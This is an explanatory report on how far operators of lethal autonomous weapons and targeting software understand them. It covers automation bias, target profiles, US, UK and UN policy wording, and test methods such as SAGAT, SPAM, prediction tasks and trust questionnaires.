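# Testing Whether Operators of Lethal Systems Understand Them: Automation Bias, Interface Tests and Human Control

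## Background: operators, target profiles and automation bias

Armed forces use software to find and recommend targets, and some of their weapons, once activated, pick out and attack a target with no further human action. An operator, in the wide sense, is anyone who activates or supervises such a system or approves its output, from the sailor at a console to the commander who signs off a target. A person who approves a strike without knowing what the software can recognise, or how old its information is, provides little protection against mistakes. Weapons testers, accident investigators and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have therefore looked for ways to check what operators understand.

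### Three working arrangements

Where a person approves each target, a decision-support system searches for targets. This software gathers data, such as drone video or satellite pictures, and recommends targets or actions. The operator sees a point on a map, perhaps with an image or a score, and can accept the recommendation, reject it or ask for more information. No attack follows until someone approves the target. Military writers call this having a human in the loop. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, does not count a weapon used this way as autonomous in itself, even if machine learning picks out the target.

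When a person supervises a system and can veto its attacks, the system attacks unless someone stops it. Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles carry active protection systems, which do much the same against rockets. The operator sees tracks (the moving symbols that stand for detected objects), a label for each, and the state of the weapon. The operator decides only whether to cancel or suspend the attack, and may have only a few seconds to do so against a missile.

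A person can also activate a weapon that then finds its own target, without anyone watching the individual strike. Naval mines work this way. So do some loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until a sensor detects an object that matches the target profile. The operator gets almost all of their information beforehand, from maps, intelligence reports and the weapon's settings, and decides where the weapon may search, for how long and for what kind of object. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that such users will probably not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. It concludes that they have to judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of activity.

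The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can veto its attacks. According to the ICRC, nearly all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor, though mines do not.

The arrangements overlap, and militaries can move between them. Bloomberg reporters read a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Their article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

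In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the components that identify and validate a candidate target may change with the circumstances. An operator may therefore have to find out which machine identified the target before asking how far to trust the identification.

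### The interface and the target profile

Operators rarely see the target directly. They work through a human-machine interface, the displays, controls, alerts and messages that operator and system use to communicate. Puscas writes that an interface lets people monitor a process, change settings and override the machine, and that it also shows them the system's condition and, for remote systems, the place where it is operating. An interface can therefore fail an operator by leaving out something they need to know or by offering no quick way to act on what they do know.

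A machine's target profile is the set of sensor readings or data features that leads it to attack or recommend an attack. The simplest profiles are mechanical. *Target profiles* (2020), which Richard Moyes wrote for the British campaign organisation Article 36, gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms. Other weapons match the heat shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the signature of a radar. In decision-support software, the profile may be a pattern in records, such as someone's movements or contacts.

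In every case the profile stands in for what the designers meant to target. The mine's designers meant to target enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow also weighs more than 10 kilograms. Moyes draws this as two overlapping circles, one for the intended targets and one for everything that matches the profile. A tight profile misses intended targets whose readings differ slightly from the pattern. If the profile is loose, more unintended things match it, and the user has to limit more strictly where and when the weapon is used.

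Moyes doesn't expect a commander to know the sensor thresholds. The commander needs to know what they mean in practice, which depends on earlier work by other people. If testers try a heat-seeking profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles, nobody involved has found out what it does near a bus. Machine learning makes such behaviour harder to discover, because an object may trigger a false match without resembling the target in any way a person would notice.

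### Four things an operator must know

A hypothetical case helps separate the kinds of knowledge involved. A commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar somewhere in a coastal district and launches a loitering munition. Its receiver picks up radio pulses with a certain rhythm in a certain frequency band, and the munition dives at the source.

The commander needs to know what the system can do, including how far away the receiver can detect a radar, how long the munition can stay in the air, and whether a recall order still works once the radio link drops.

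A commander could know the munition's range and endurance figures by heart and still not know **where it fails**. If the radar's crew switch it off during the dive, the munition may fly on to an outdated position. A cheap decoy transmitter may draw it away, or a hillside may reflect the pulses and make them seem to come from somewhere else.

A civilian object can also **fit the target profile** by accident. The district has a port, an airfield and a weather station, each with its own radar, and the pulses of the harbour radar happen to be close to those of the military one. The profile also contains no information about the surroundings, so a military radar beside a clinic matches just as well as one in an empty field.

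The last element is **how certain and how old the information is**. The commander's belief that the air-defence radar is in the district is based on a satellite picture from yesterday evening, and the list of civilian transmitters may be three months old. Data age is the time since the information behind a displayed track or target record was last observed or verified. It is easy to confuse with how often the screen refreshes, but a symbol that the computer redraws every second can be based on an observation from the day before.

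Suppose the munition matches the military radar 95% of the time when it comes within range, and wrongly matches each civilian radar 5% of the time. With one military and three civilian radars in the district, many such flights would produce on average 0.95 correct matches for every 0.15 wrong ones, so about 86% of matches would be correct. If the military radar drove away overnight, every match would be a civilian radar, even though the munition and its test results had not changed. A commander who reads "95%" on a data sheet as the chance of hitting the right target has misunderstood the number, and the mistake is dangerous when the commander is relying on yesterday's information about where the radars are.

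This is also one of the easier cases, because a military radar remains a military object wherever it goes. The ICRC lists radars among the usual targets of today's autonomous weapons. Objects that become targets only through their use are harder cases. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. The bus looks the same in both uses, so an operator can tell them apart only with up-to-date information.

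### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces it to the user's own experience and confidence, the system's design, and the organisation's rules and training. In one of its examples, which involves no AI, faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. The people in charge chose to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing, despite plenty of evidence pointing to the software.

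Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when planning software wrongly marks the coastal district as free of civilian radars and the commander launches. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a supervisor on a warship lets an attack on an airliner go ahead because no warning appeared beside its track. People who approve recommendations one by one are mostly exposed to commission errors, while supervisors are more exposed to omission errors because their job is to step in.

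Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Lecture slides from NASA define it as the failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that it arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. Researchers disagree about where one term ends and the other begins. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Kahn and colleagues place both kinds of error under automation bias. It is simplest to use "complacency" for the state of not watching and "omission error" for one of its results.

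People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice they should have followed. Kahn and colleagues attribute the harm in one case involving Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, to a bias against the automation. Teaching operators to distrust the machine therefore does not solve the problem. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting its output when it is not.

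Calibration is hard to judge from an operator's aggregate behaviour. If software gets 95 of 100 recommendations right, an operator who rejects only the five wrong ones has the same acceptance rate as an operator who rejects five at random. The second operator would catch, on average, only one error in 20.

### Why a more accurate system can get less scrutiny

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley argues that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) describes this problem, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum.

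Checking a recommendation takes time, and with a good system the check nearly always confirms what the screen already showed. Operators with other work to do learn that checking is wasted effort, and most days they are right. They also see so few errors that they never learn what one looks like, and their ability to do the task unaided fades from lack of use. Knowing that a system needs supervision does little to keep people attentive. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use.

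More accurate software can let fewer errors through even if its operators are less wary. In another invented example, a system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and wary operators catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A system that is right 99% of the time makes only 10 errors, and if relaxed operators catch 2 of them, 8 get through. The result is better because the software makes fewer errors, even though the operators catch a smaller share of them.

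If the better system moves to unfamiliar terrain where its accuracy drops to 90%, and operators still catch only one error in five, 80 errors get through in 1,000 recommendations, four times as many as with the old system. Higher volume can have the same effect. If the better system keeps its accuracy but lets a unit process 10,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, it makes 100 errors, and again 80 get through. Trust can also carry over from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first encountered a more capable automated system brought a baseline of trust to other, possibly less capable ones.

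The value of the human check is part of the dispute over meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding of an attack, and enough time and power over it, for it to count as their decision. The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase, and states disagree about what it requires and whether it should bind them. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said at the September 2026 UN talks that the agreed text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

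## What theories and official rules ask the operator to understand

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not specify what a tester should check. In the best-known attempt to define it, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions: tracking, which concerns how a system behaves, and tracing, which concerns what somebody knows about it.

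### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from a school in the philosophy of free will which holds that people control an action if the process behind it would have responded to a good reason to act otherwise.

A loitering munition that homes in on radar pulses will dive at a radar beside a clinic, even though the clinic gives its commander a strong reason to hold back. On its own, the munition does not track that reason. A commander can make up for this by checking a current map of medical sites before setting the search area, because the tracking condition covers the people and procedures around a machine as well as the machine.

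The natural test uses pairs of cases. Testers change one fact that ought to stop the attack, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. They also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of a symbol, and see whether the decision stays the same. If they add a clinic in 20 cases and the operators call off the attack in only six, the arrangement responds to that reason less than a third of the time. Having a human in the loop does not make up for that, nor does the operators' ability to recite the law on protecting hospitals. The testers need to agree beforehand which facts ought to stop an attack, and the law settles only some of them.

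The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. A tester would have to identify this person and test their understanding of both points.

The tracing condition is hard to test because the relevant knowledge is usually divided among several people. An engineer may know that the munition flies on to an outdated position when the radar goes silent, and an intelligence analyst may know that the list of civilian transmitters is three months old, while the commander knows neither fact. All three could pass an exam for their own job even though nobody understands this particular strike. The condition's wording also lets the engineer satisfy it in the operator's place, so an operator's failed exam doesn't prove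 that tracing has failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept someone who is merely "in a position to understand". On that reading, the tester could skip the exam and check whether the person had the manual, the training and the time.

### Weak and strong automation bias

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two forms of the bias. In weak automation bias, the operator acts on the machine's cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting contrary evidence that was easy to reach. They regard this form as close to complacency and plausibly negligent. In strong automation bias, the operator knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They describe this form as deference, in which the operator gives the machine's output more authority than the other evidence.

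Both forms of automation bias require contrary evidence that the operator could have found. If every available source agrees with a wrong recommendation, an operator who accepts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Their example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They argue that if analysts had only seconds for each name, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of seconds-long decisions were probably incorrect. Whether or not those reports were right, a trial that leaves operators no time to check anything mostly measures the effects of workload.

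A hypothetical case shows what a knowledge test can find. Planning software recommends a strike on a building, while a second display shows that the drone footage behind the recommendation is two days old. An operator with weak bias never opens the second display, and can't say how old the footage is when an examiner stops the exercise to ask. A written exam might have revealed the gap earlier if the operator didn't know the display existed. An operator with strong bias has opened the display and gets full marks for stating the date correctly, but still approves the strike.

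Even for weak bias, a classroom exam detects only part of the problem, because people can know where to look and still not look. Testers learn more if they record what operators opened as well as what they decided. Suppose 100 operators each receive one wrong recommendation and 40 approve it. The log shows that 30 of those 40 never opened the second display and 10 did. Lessons about where to find the date may help some of the 30, but the other 10 already knew where to find it.

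Some older experiments suggest that knowledge alone does not prevent automation bias. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, cites studies in which pilots relied too heavily on automated systems even after learning that the systems could fail. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and others that points to different causes in different settings. When the relevant data were easy to see, a belief that computers decide better than people strongly predicted whether participants followed advice that the data contradicted. When information took effort to find, attention and effort mattered much more than that belief. So tests probably measure mostly deference when the contrary evidence is on the main screen, and mostly vigilance when it is hidden behind several menus.

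Following the machine against contrary evidence is sometimes correct. If a recommendation is right 95% of the time, the odds in its favour are 19 to 1. If a contrary sensor reading turns up three times as often with wrong recommendations as with right ones, it lowers those odds to about 6.3 to 1, and the recommendation is still 86% likely to be right. If the reading turns up 100 times as often with wrong recommendations, the figure is about 16%. Trusting the recommendation is reasonable in the 86% case and badly mistaken in the 16% case, although both look like "ignoring the evidence". (Whether 86% is enough to justify a strike is a separate legal question.) Testers therefore need to specify the strength of the contrary evidence before they call an operator biased.

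### Criminal responsibility

An operator's beliefs also affect whether an unlawful attack is a war crime, because war crimes have a mental element. Coco, who teaches law at the University of Essex, argues that automation bias may remove this element. In 2003, an American Patriot missile crew shot down a British aircraft that their system had wrongly identified as a missile. Coco imagines the same incident with a civilian aircraft. An operator who noticed the error and deliberately let the attack go ahead would have acted intentionally, and holding that person responsible would be fairly straightforward. A biased operator might sincerely believe that the airliner was a missile, and so might never have intended to attack civilians.

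The legal standard determines how far this protects the operator. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and it allows a mistake of fact as a defence if it negates the mental element. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower threshold in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb commander Stanislav Galić. It held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not.

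Under these standards, an operator who never looks at the evidence (weak bias) may be in a safer legal position than one who looks and still defers to the machine (strong bias). Weak bias resembles negligence, which would not satisfy either standard. Strong bias comes closer to recklessness, because the operator had seen evidence against the machine's choice of target. But an operator who was convinced that the machine was right could still deny having been aware of a serious risk.

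Test records could change that, because a prosecutor who can show that the operator had passed an exam on this exact failure has some evidence of awareness. If the armed force never tested its operators, they can more easily plead ignorance, and suspicion moves to the commanders who fielded the system. This gives a force a bad reason to avoid testing unless it is required to test. Coco's own conclusion is that legislators and armed forces should counter the bias beforehand, through law, organisation and technical design.

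### American, British and shared policies

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, which must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training must explain how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions. According to a department summary, the weapon must also have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

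The interface clause is the easiest to turn into a test because it specifies whom to recruit. Testers can show trained operators the screen and check whether they understand it. But trained operators may readily understand a screen that doesn't show how old its data is. The judgment clause is even less useful for testing. It covers only whether the design allows people to exercise judgment, so a weapon could comply even if its operators approved everything.

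This wording may change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing and evaluation or curtailed human judgment. That summer, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

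In Congress there are moves to put requirements into law. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports, the Senate Armed Services Committee included the "appropriate levels" phrase in its draft defence bill for 2027. A separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), has more for a tester to work with. It would require:

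- interfaces that clearly separate what the operator has to do from what the weapon will do
- feedback in real or near-real time on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data behind the output
- training materials that operators and commanders review every quarter
- records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after an attack.

Schiff introduced the bill in June 2026, and it is not law. Its feedback clause comes close to requiring the screen to show how old the data is, but does not quite do so, and plentiful, clear data can still be out of date. The bill would also cover AI-enabled weapon systems that only recommend or prioritise targets for a person to approve.

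The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states, including many allies, had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote its training provision, under which personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI should "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations. The training should enable them to make judgments that fit the context, and it should reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision applies to the commander who approves a target as well as the operator, and to decision-support software as well as weapons.

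The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) similarly requires that the relevant individuals "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to achieve this. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, finds that Australia's partners use three different policy wordings. It offers five draft procedures for units because the formal doctrine process has not yet released any.

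### The UN texts

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, worked on a draft that it revised after each round. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and expected effects "are understood" by testing the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and by training operators and the chain of command. States should also provide understandable interfaces. The people responsible for using a weapon should be able to "adequately" anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

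The May 2025 draft of the clause on automation bias, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" the bias. By December the wording had changed to "prevent and mitigate". The change removed "detect", the word that most clearly implied testing, since nobody can detect automation bias without some kind of test.

The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers a session in the last week of talks. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that questions remained about the scope and method of testing, including what counts as a realistic simulation. Russia proposed adding that the purpose of testing is to assess the weapons' performance. This amendment would have drawn attention away from the operator, because a weapon can perform well in a trial that includes no ordinary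 operator.

Delegates also argued over four properties of the weapons: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Pakistan's delegate made the clearest case for keeping them, arguing that a person can judge an attack in advance only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and stays consistent (reliability), and that investigators can establish what happened only if the weapon leaves a record they can follow and explain. Earlier in the same session, Russia had objected that several of these concepts had no clear meaning in practice. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits all four. The text does affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment.

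The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it the following week and described a requirement that the use and expected effects of the weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If his summary follows the report's wording, the requirement is weaker than the one in the December draft, because a weapon can be understandable even if the operator on duty has never understood it.

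The agreed elements also leave out many operators, because they cover weapons that can select and engage targets themselves but not software that only recommends targets. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch closed one possible gap by recording the understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the individual objects. The situation is different if the people planning the attack have identified a particular formation themselves.

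Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and "develop" was the compromise. The convention works by consensus, so any single state can block a rule, the Associated Press notes in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Precise demands about testing would need the consent of the states that objected to vaguer ones in September.

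### "Appropriate" judgment and "adequate" understanding

American officials defend "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains their reasoning that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard could hamper forces whose enemies follow none. The right amount of human input also varies. A defensive system under drone attack may need less than a loitering munition over a city. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the American delegation complained that states understand "human control" in different ways and asked the group to specify measures instead. In March 2026 the delegation rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

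That last argument is a good one for a tester, since a specific measure is much easier to test than a general phrase. But the case for flexibility shows only that one threshold won't suit every weapon, which is no reason against making each weapons programme set its own. In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani warn that without additions such as minimum review protocols, the American standard may become more formal than substantive.

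The ICRC starts from the weapon's effects. In its August 2026 paper, it defended both a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These restrictions would reduce how much an operator has to know; for example, someone whose weapon may attack only warships would not have to find out whether a bus is carrying soldiers.

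Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, puts more weight on the user's knowledge. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful human control. The phrase presumably means knowing what a system will do and when, without having to read its code. The coalition also wants testing and training to be binding on states, and its *Box IV* (2026) asked for the removal of a phrase that set them apart from states' legal obligations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the coalition wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

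Each position suggests a different test. For the American standard, testers would check whether trained operators have the information, time and controls to decide for or against using force. For the ICRC's approach, they would ask operators to predict what the weapon will strike within a given area and period, then compare the answers with trial results. For functional understanding, they would examine operators on how the system behaves. An operator could do well on one test and badly on another, for example by using a clear interface with ease but failing to predict that a harbour radar will attract the munition. None of the three positions sets the level required, and "adequate" and "appropriate" are equally imprecise.

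### Does any rule set a pass mark?

The theories and official rules differ in whom they cover and how they word the requirement that operators understand the system, but none sets a minimum score, an acceptable rate of missed errors or a number of trials.

| Text | Who has to understand | How well | Checks it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators and commanders | Interface "readily" understandable; "appropriate" judgment | Realistic testing of the weapon; review of training |
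| Political Declaration (2023) | Anyone who uses military AI or approves its use | "Sufficiently" | Training, with no test of its results |
| British policy (2022) | "Relevant individuals" | "Appropriately" | Mechanisms in the design |
| GGE on LAWS, draft of December 2025 | Operators and the chain of command | Effects "adequately" anticipated | Testing with realistic simulations; training |
| U.S. Senate bill (2026, not law) | Operators and designated commanders | Interface "readily" understandable; "adequate" training | Quarterly review of training; records for review after attacks |

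Most of the testing these texts require is of weapons. They usually require training for people, and a force can meet that requirement by holding the course, regardless of what the students learn. Only the Senate bill specifies how often anything must happen, and the quarterly review it describes is not an exam.

Military buyers could still set a number in procurement contracts, stating what share of seeded errors (mistakes that testers plant deliberately) trained operators must catch before the buyer accepts the system. The UN's disarmament office lists a briefing on research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treats procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will work together (UNODA, 2026). Testers could also adapt the realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons that the UN's disarmament research institute used in four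 workshops for delegates during the September talks. The institute's staff wrote these scenarios for legal analysis, each with questions about the law, so testers would have to add a working interface, a time limit and an agreed right answer. The Pentagon's guidance for evaluating interfaces and for operational testing covers methods in more detail than any of the policies in the table.

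## How operator understanding is measured

A pass mark in a procurement contract needs something testers can count. Testers cannot observe understanding directly, so they infer it from operators' answers, self-ratings and decisions. Much of this work rests on situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening around them. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends Endsley's three levels of situation awareness as a common definition for military testers: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. The commander looking for a coastal radar perceives that the satellite picture dates from yesterday evening. Comprehension means realising that the radar may have moved since then, and projection means expecting the munition to find the harbour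 radar instead.

### Questions during a simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know about the situation at a given moment. While they carry out a mission in a simulator, the tester freezes it at unpredictable moments and hides the displays. The operators then answer a few questions, such as where the nearest civilian vessel is or when a drone last detected the target. The tester compares their answers with the simulator's record and resumes the mission. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

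The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays in view. Operators get a signal that a question is waiting, accept the question when they have time, and look up the answer if they need to. Most answers are correct because the information is on the screen, so testers mainly record how long a correct answer takes.

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both SAGAT and SPAM on 12 experienced air traffic control instructors. For SAGAT, a laptop beeped, the traffic froze, and the instructor turned away from the radar screen to answer questions. For SPAM, the phone rang, and the experimenter read out the question and started a timer. Each question had two possible answers. For example, the instructor might have to say which of two named aircraft was lower.

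Operators can do well on SPAM by knowing where to look, which is often all the job requires. Controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about things they could normally read off the screen. But because SPAM rewards knowing where to look, it is poor at detecting weak automation bias. An operator who would never have opened the page with the date of the footage will open it when asked for the date, and may answer within seconds. That operator would fail the question on SAGAT, but so would a colleague who checked the date and then forgot it. A log of the pages each of them opened would show which one had checked.

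Before writing questions, testers need to know what information the job requires. Green and colleagues recommend interviewing experienced operators and working down from their goals to the decisions they make and the facts each decision depends on. This takes a lot of time, and a list of questions written for one role and system can't be reused for another.

Stopping a mission to ask questions could also disturb it. In the two studies in Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the pauses did not intrude on normal performance. Even so, operators who have been asked three questions about data age will probably start checking it. Mixing in questions on other subjects makes the pattern harder for them to notice.

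According to Green and colleagues, two statistical summaries of earlier research, Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) and one by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022), indicate that SAGAT and SPAM are both reliable and predict performance about equally well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, finds only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An operator can understand a situation and still decide badly, or perform well by luck without understanding it.

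The methods can reveal problems that don't show up in operators' performance. In one experiment that Green and colleagues describe, operators who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than operators with partial automation or none. But neither method fits easily into an operational test, the final realistic trial before a force fields a system, because real missions don't pause. Green and colleagues suggest short separate exercises, in a simulator or during a break of less than a day from the main trial. They also propose an untested alternative that doesn't interrupt anyone. Soldiers already have to report certain facts to their commanders, so testers could plant 50 such facts in an exercise and measure how many the soldiers report, how accurately and how soon.

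### Asking for predictions

Questions about the future seem to be more informative than questions about the present. Durso and colleagues rated their controllers partly by counting the actions left to perform when a scenario ended, with fewer meaning more efficient control. Controllers who answered questions about the future well had fewer actions left, while those who answered questions about the present well had more. The researchers suggest that a controller can concentrate on the present at the expense of what comes next. The result is tentative because the study had only 12 participants, but earlier work on chess by some of the same researchers found a similar pattern. Questions about the current position distinguished novices from better players, but only questions about the future of the game distinguished masters from intermediate players.

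These questions concerned traffic and chess positions. For an automated weapon, testers can ask about the machine itself. They show the operator the map, the settings and the latest intelligence, pause the simulation before the system acts, and ask what it will do and how sure the operator is. Then they let the simulation continue. For the loitering munition, two cases might be identical except that the enemy crew switches off the radar during the dive in one and leaves it on in the other. An operator who makes the same prediction for both hasn't understood that the munition depends on the radar's signal.

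Testers learn more from a set of cases in which the system succeeds and fails about equally often, and in which the failures have different causes. If the munition hits the intended radar in 45 of 50 cases, someone who always predicts a hit scores 90% without understanding the system.

A low score can also have two explanations. The operators may know too little, or the system may behave in ways nobody can predict, as can happen with machine learning. Testing the system's engineers on the same cases helps distinguish the two. If the engineers score 90% and the operators 60%, better training might close the gap. If both groups score 60%, training is unlikely to help much, and it becomes hard to meet the ICRC's demand that users be able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

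Prediction tests suit weapons that nobody watches after launch. But they measure only what operators know when asked, so they don't show what operators check during a busy shift.

### Trust questionnaires and self-ratings

Asking operators what they think of the system is much easier. The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists calibrated trust as an area testers should cover, and questionnaires are the usual way to measure trust. A typical one, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), has six statements such as "I can depend on the AI", each rated on a seven-point agreement scale.

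Even the scoring of such scales is unsettled. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The answers fitted two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single scale its designers had assumed. Someone with no strong feelings about a system can therefore get the same total score as someone who both trusts and distrusts it a good deal.

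The larger difficulty is that trust is an attitude that only weakly predicts behaviour, and behaviour is what matters in a strike. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected published correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how often they used it or followed it. The weighted average was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. If testers split operators into halves by trust, a correlation of 0.15 would put about 55% of the more trusting half above the median for following the machine, compared with 50% by chance. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the 0.71 came from a study of six people.

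Trust predicted monitoring somewhat better. In studies that tracked eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But in a study of 45 people who had to click to check, those who trusted the automation more also clicked more. Clicking seems closer to an operator's decision to open a second display, but one study of this size is weak evidence.

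*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, adds that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence on it, so a survey taken after a software upgrade would probably overstate how much operators had changed their habits. Greater trust can even accompany less reliance. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

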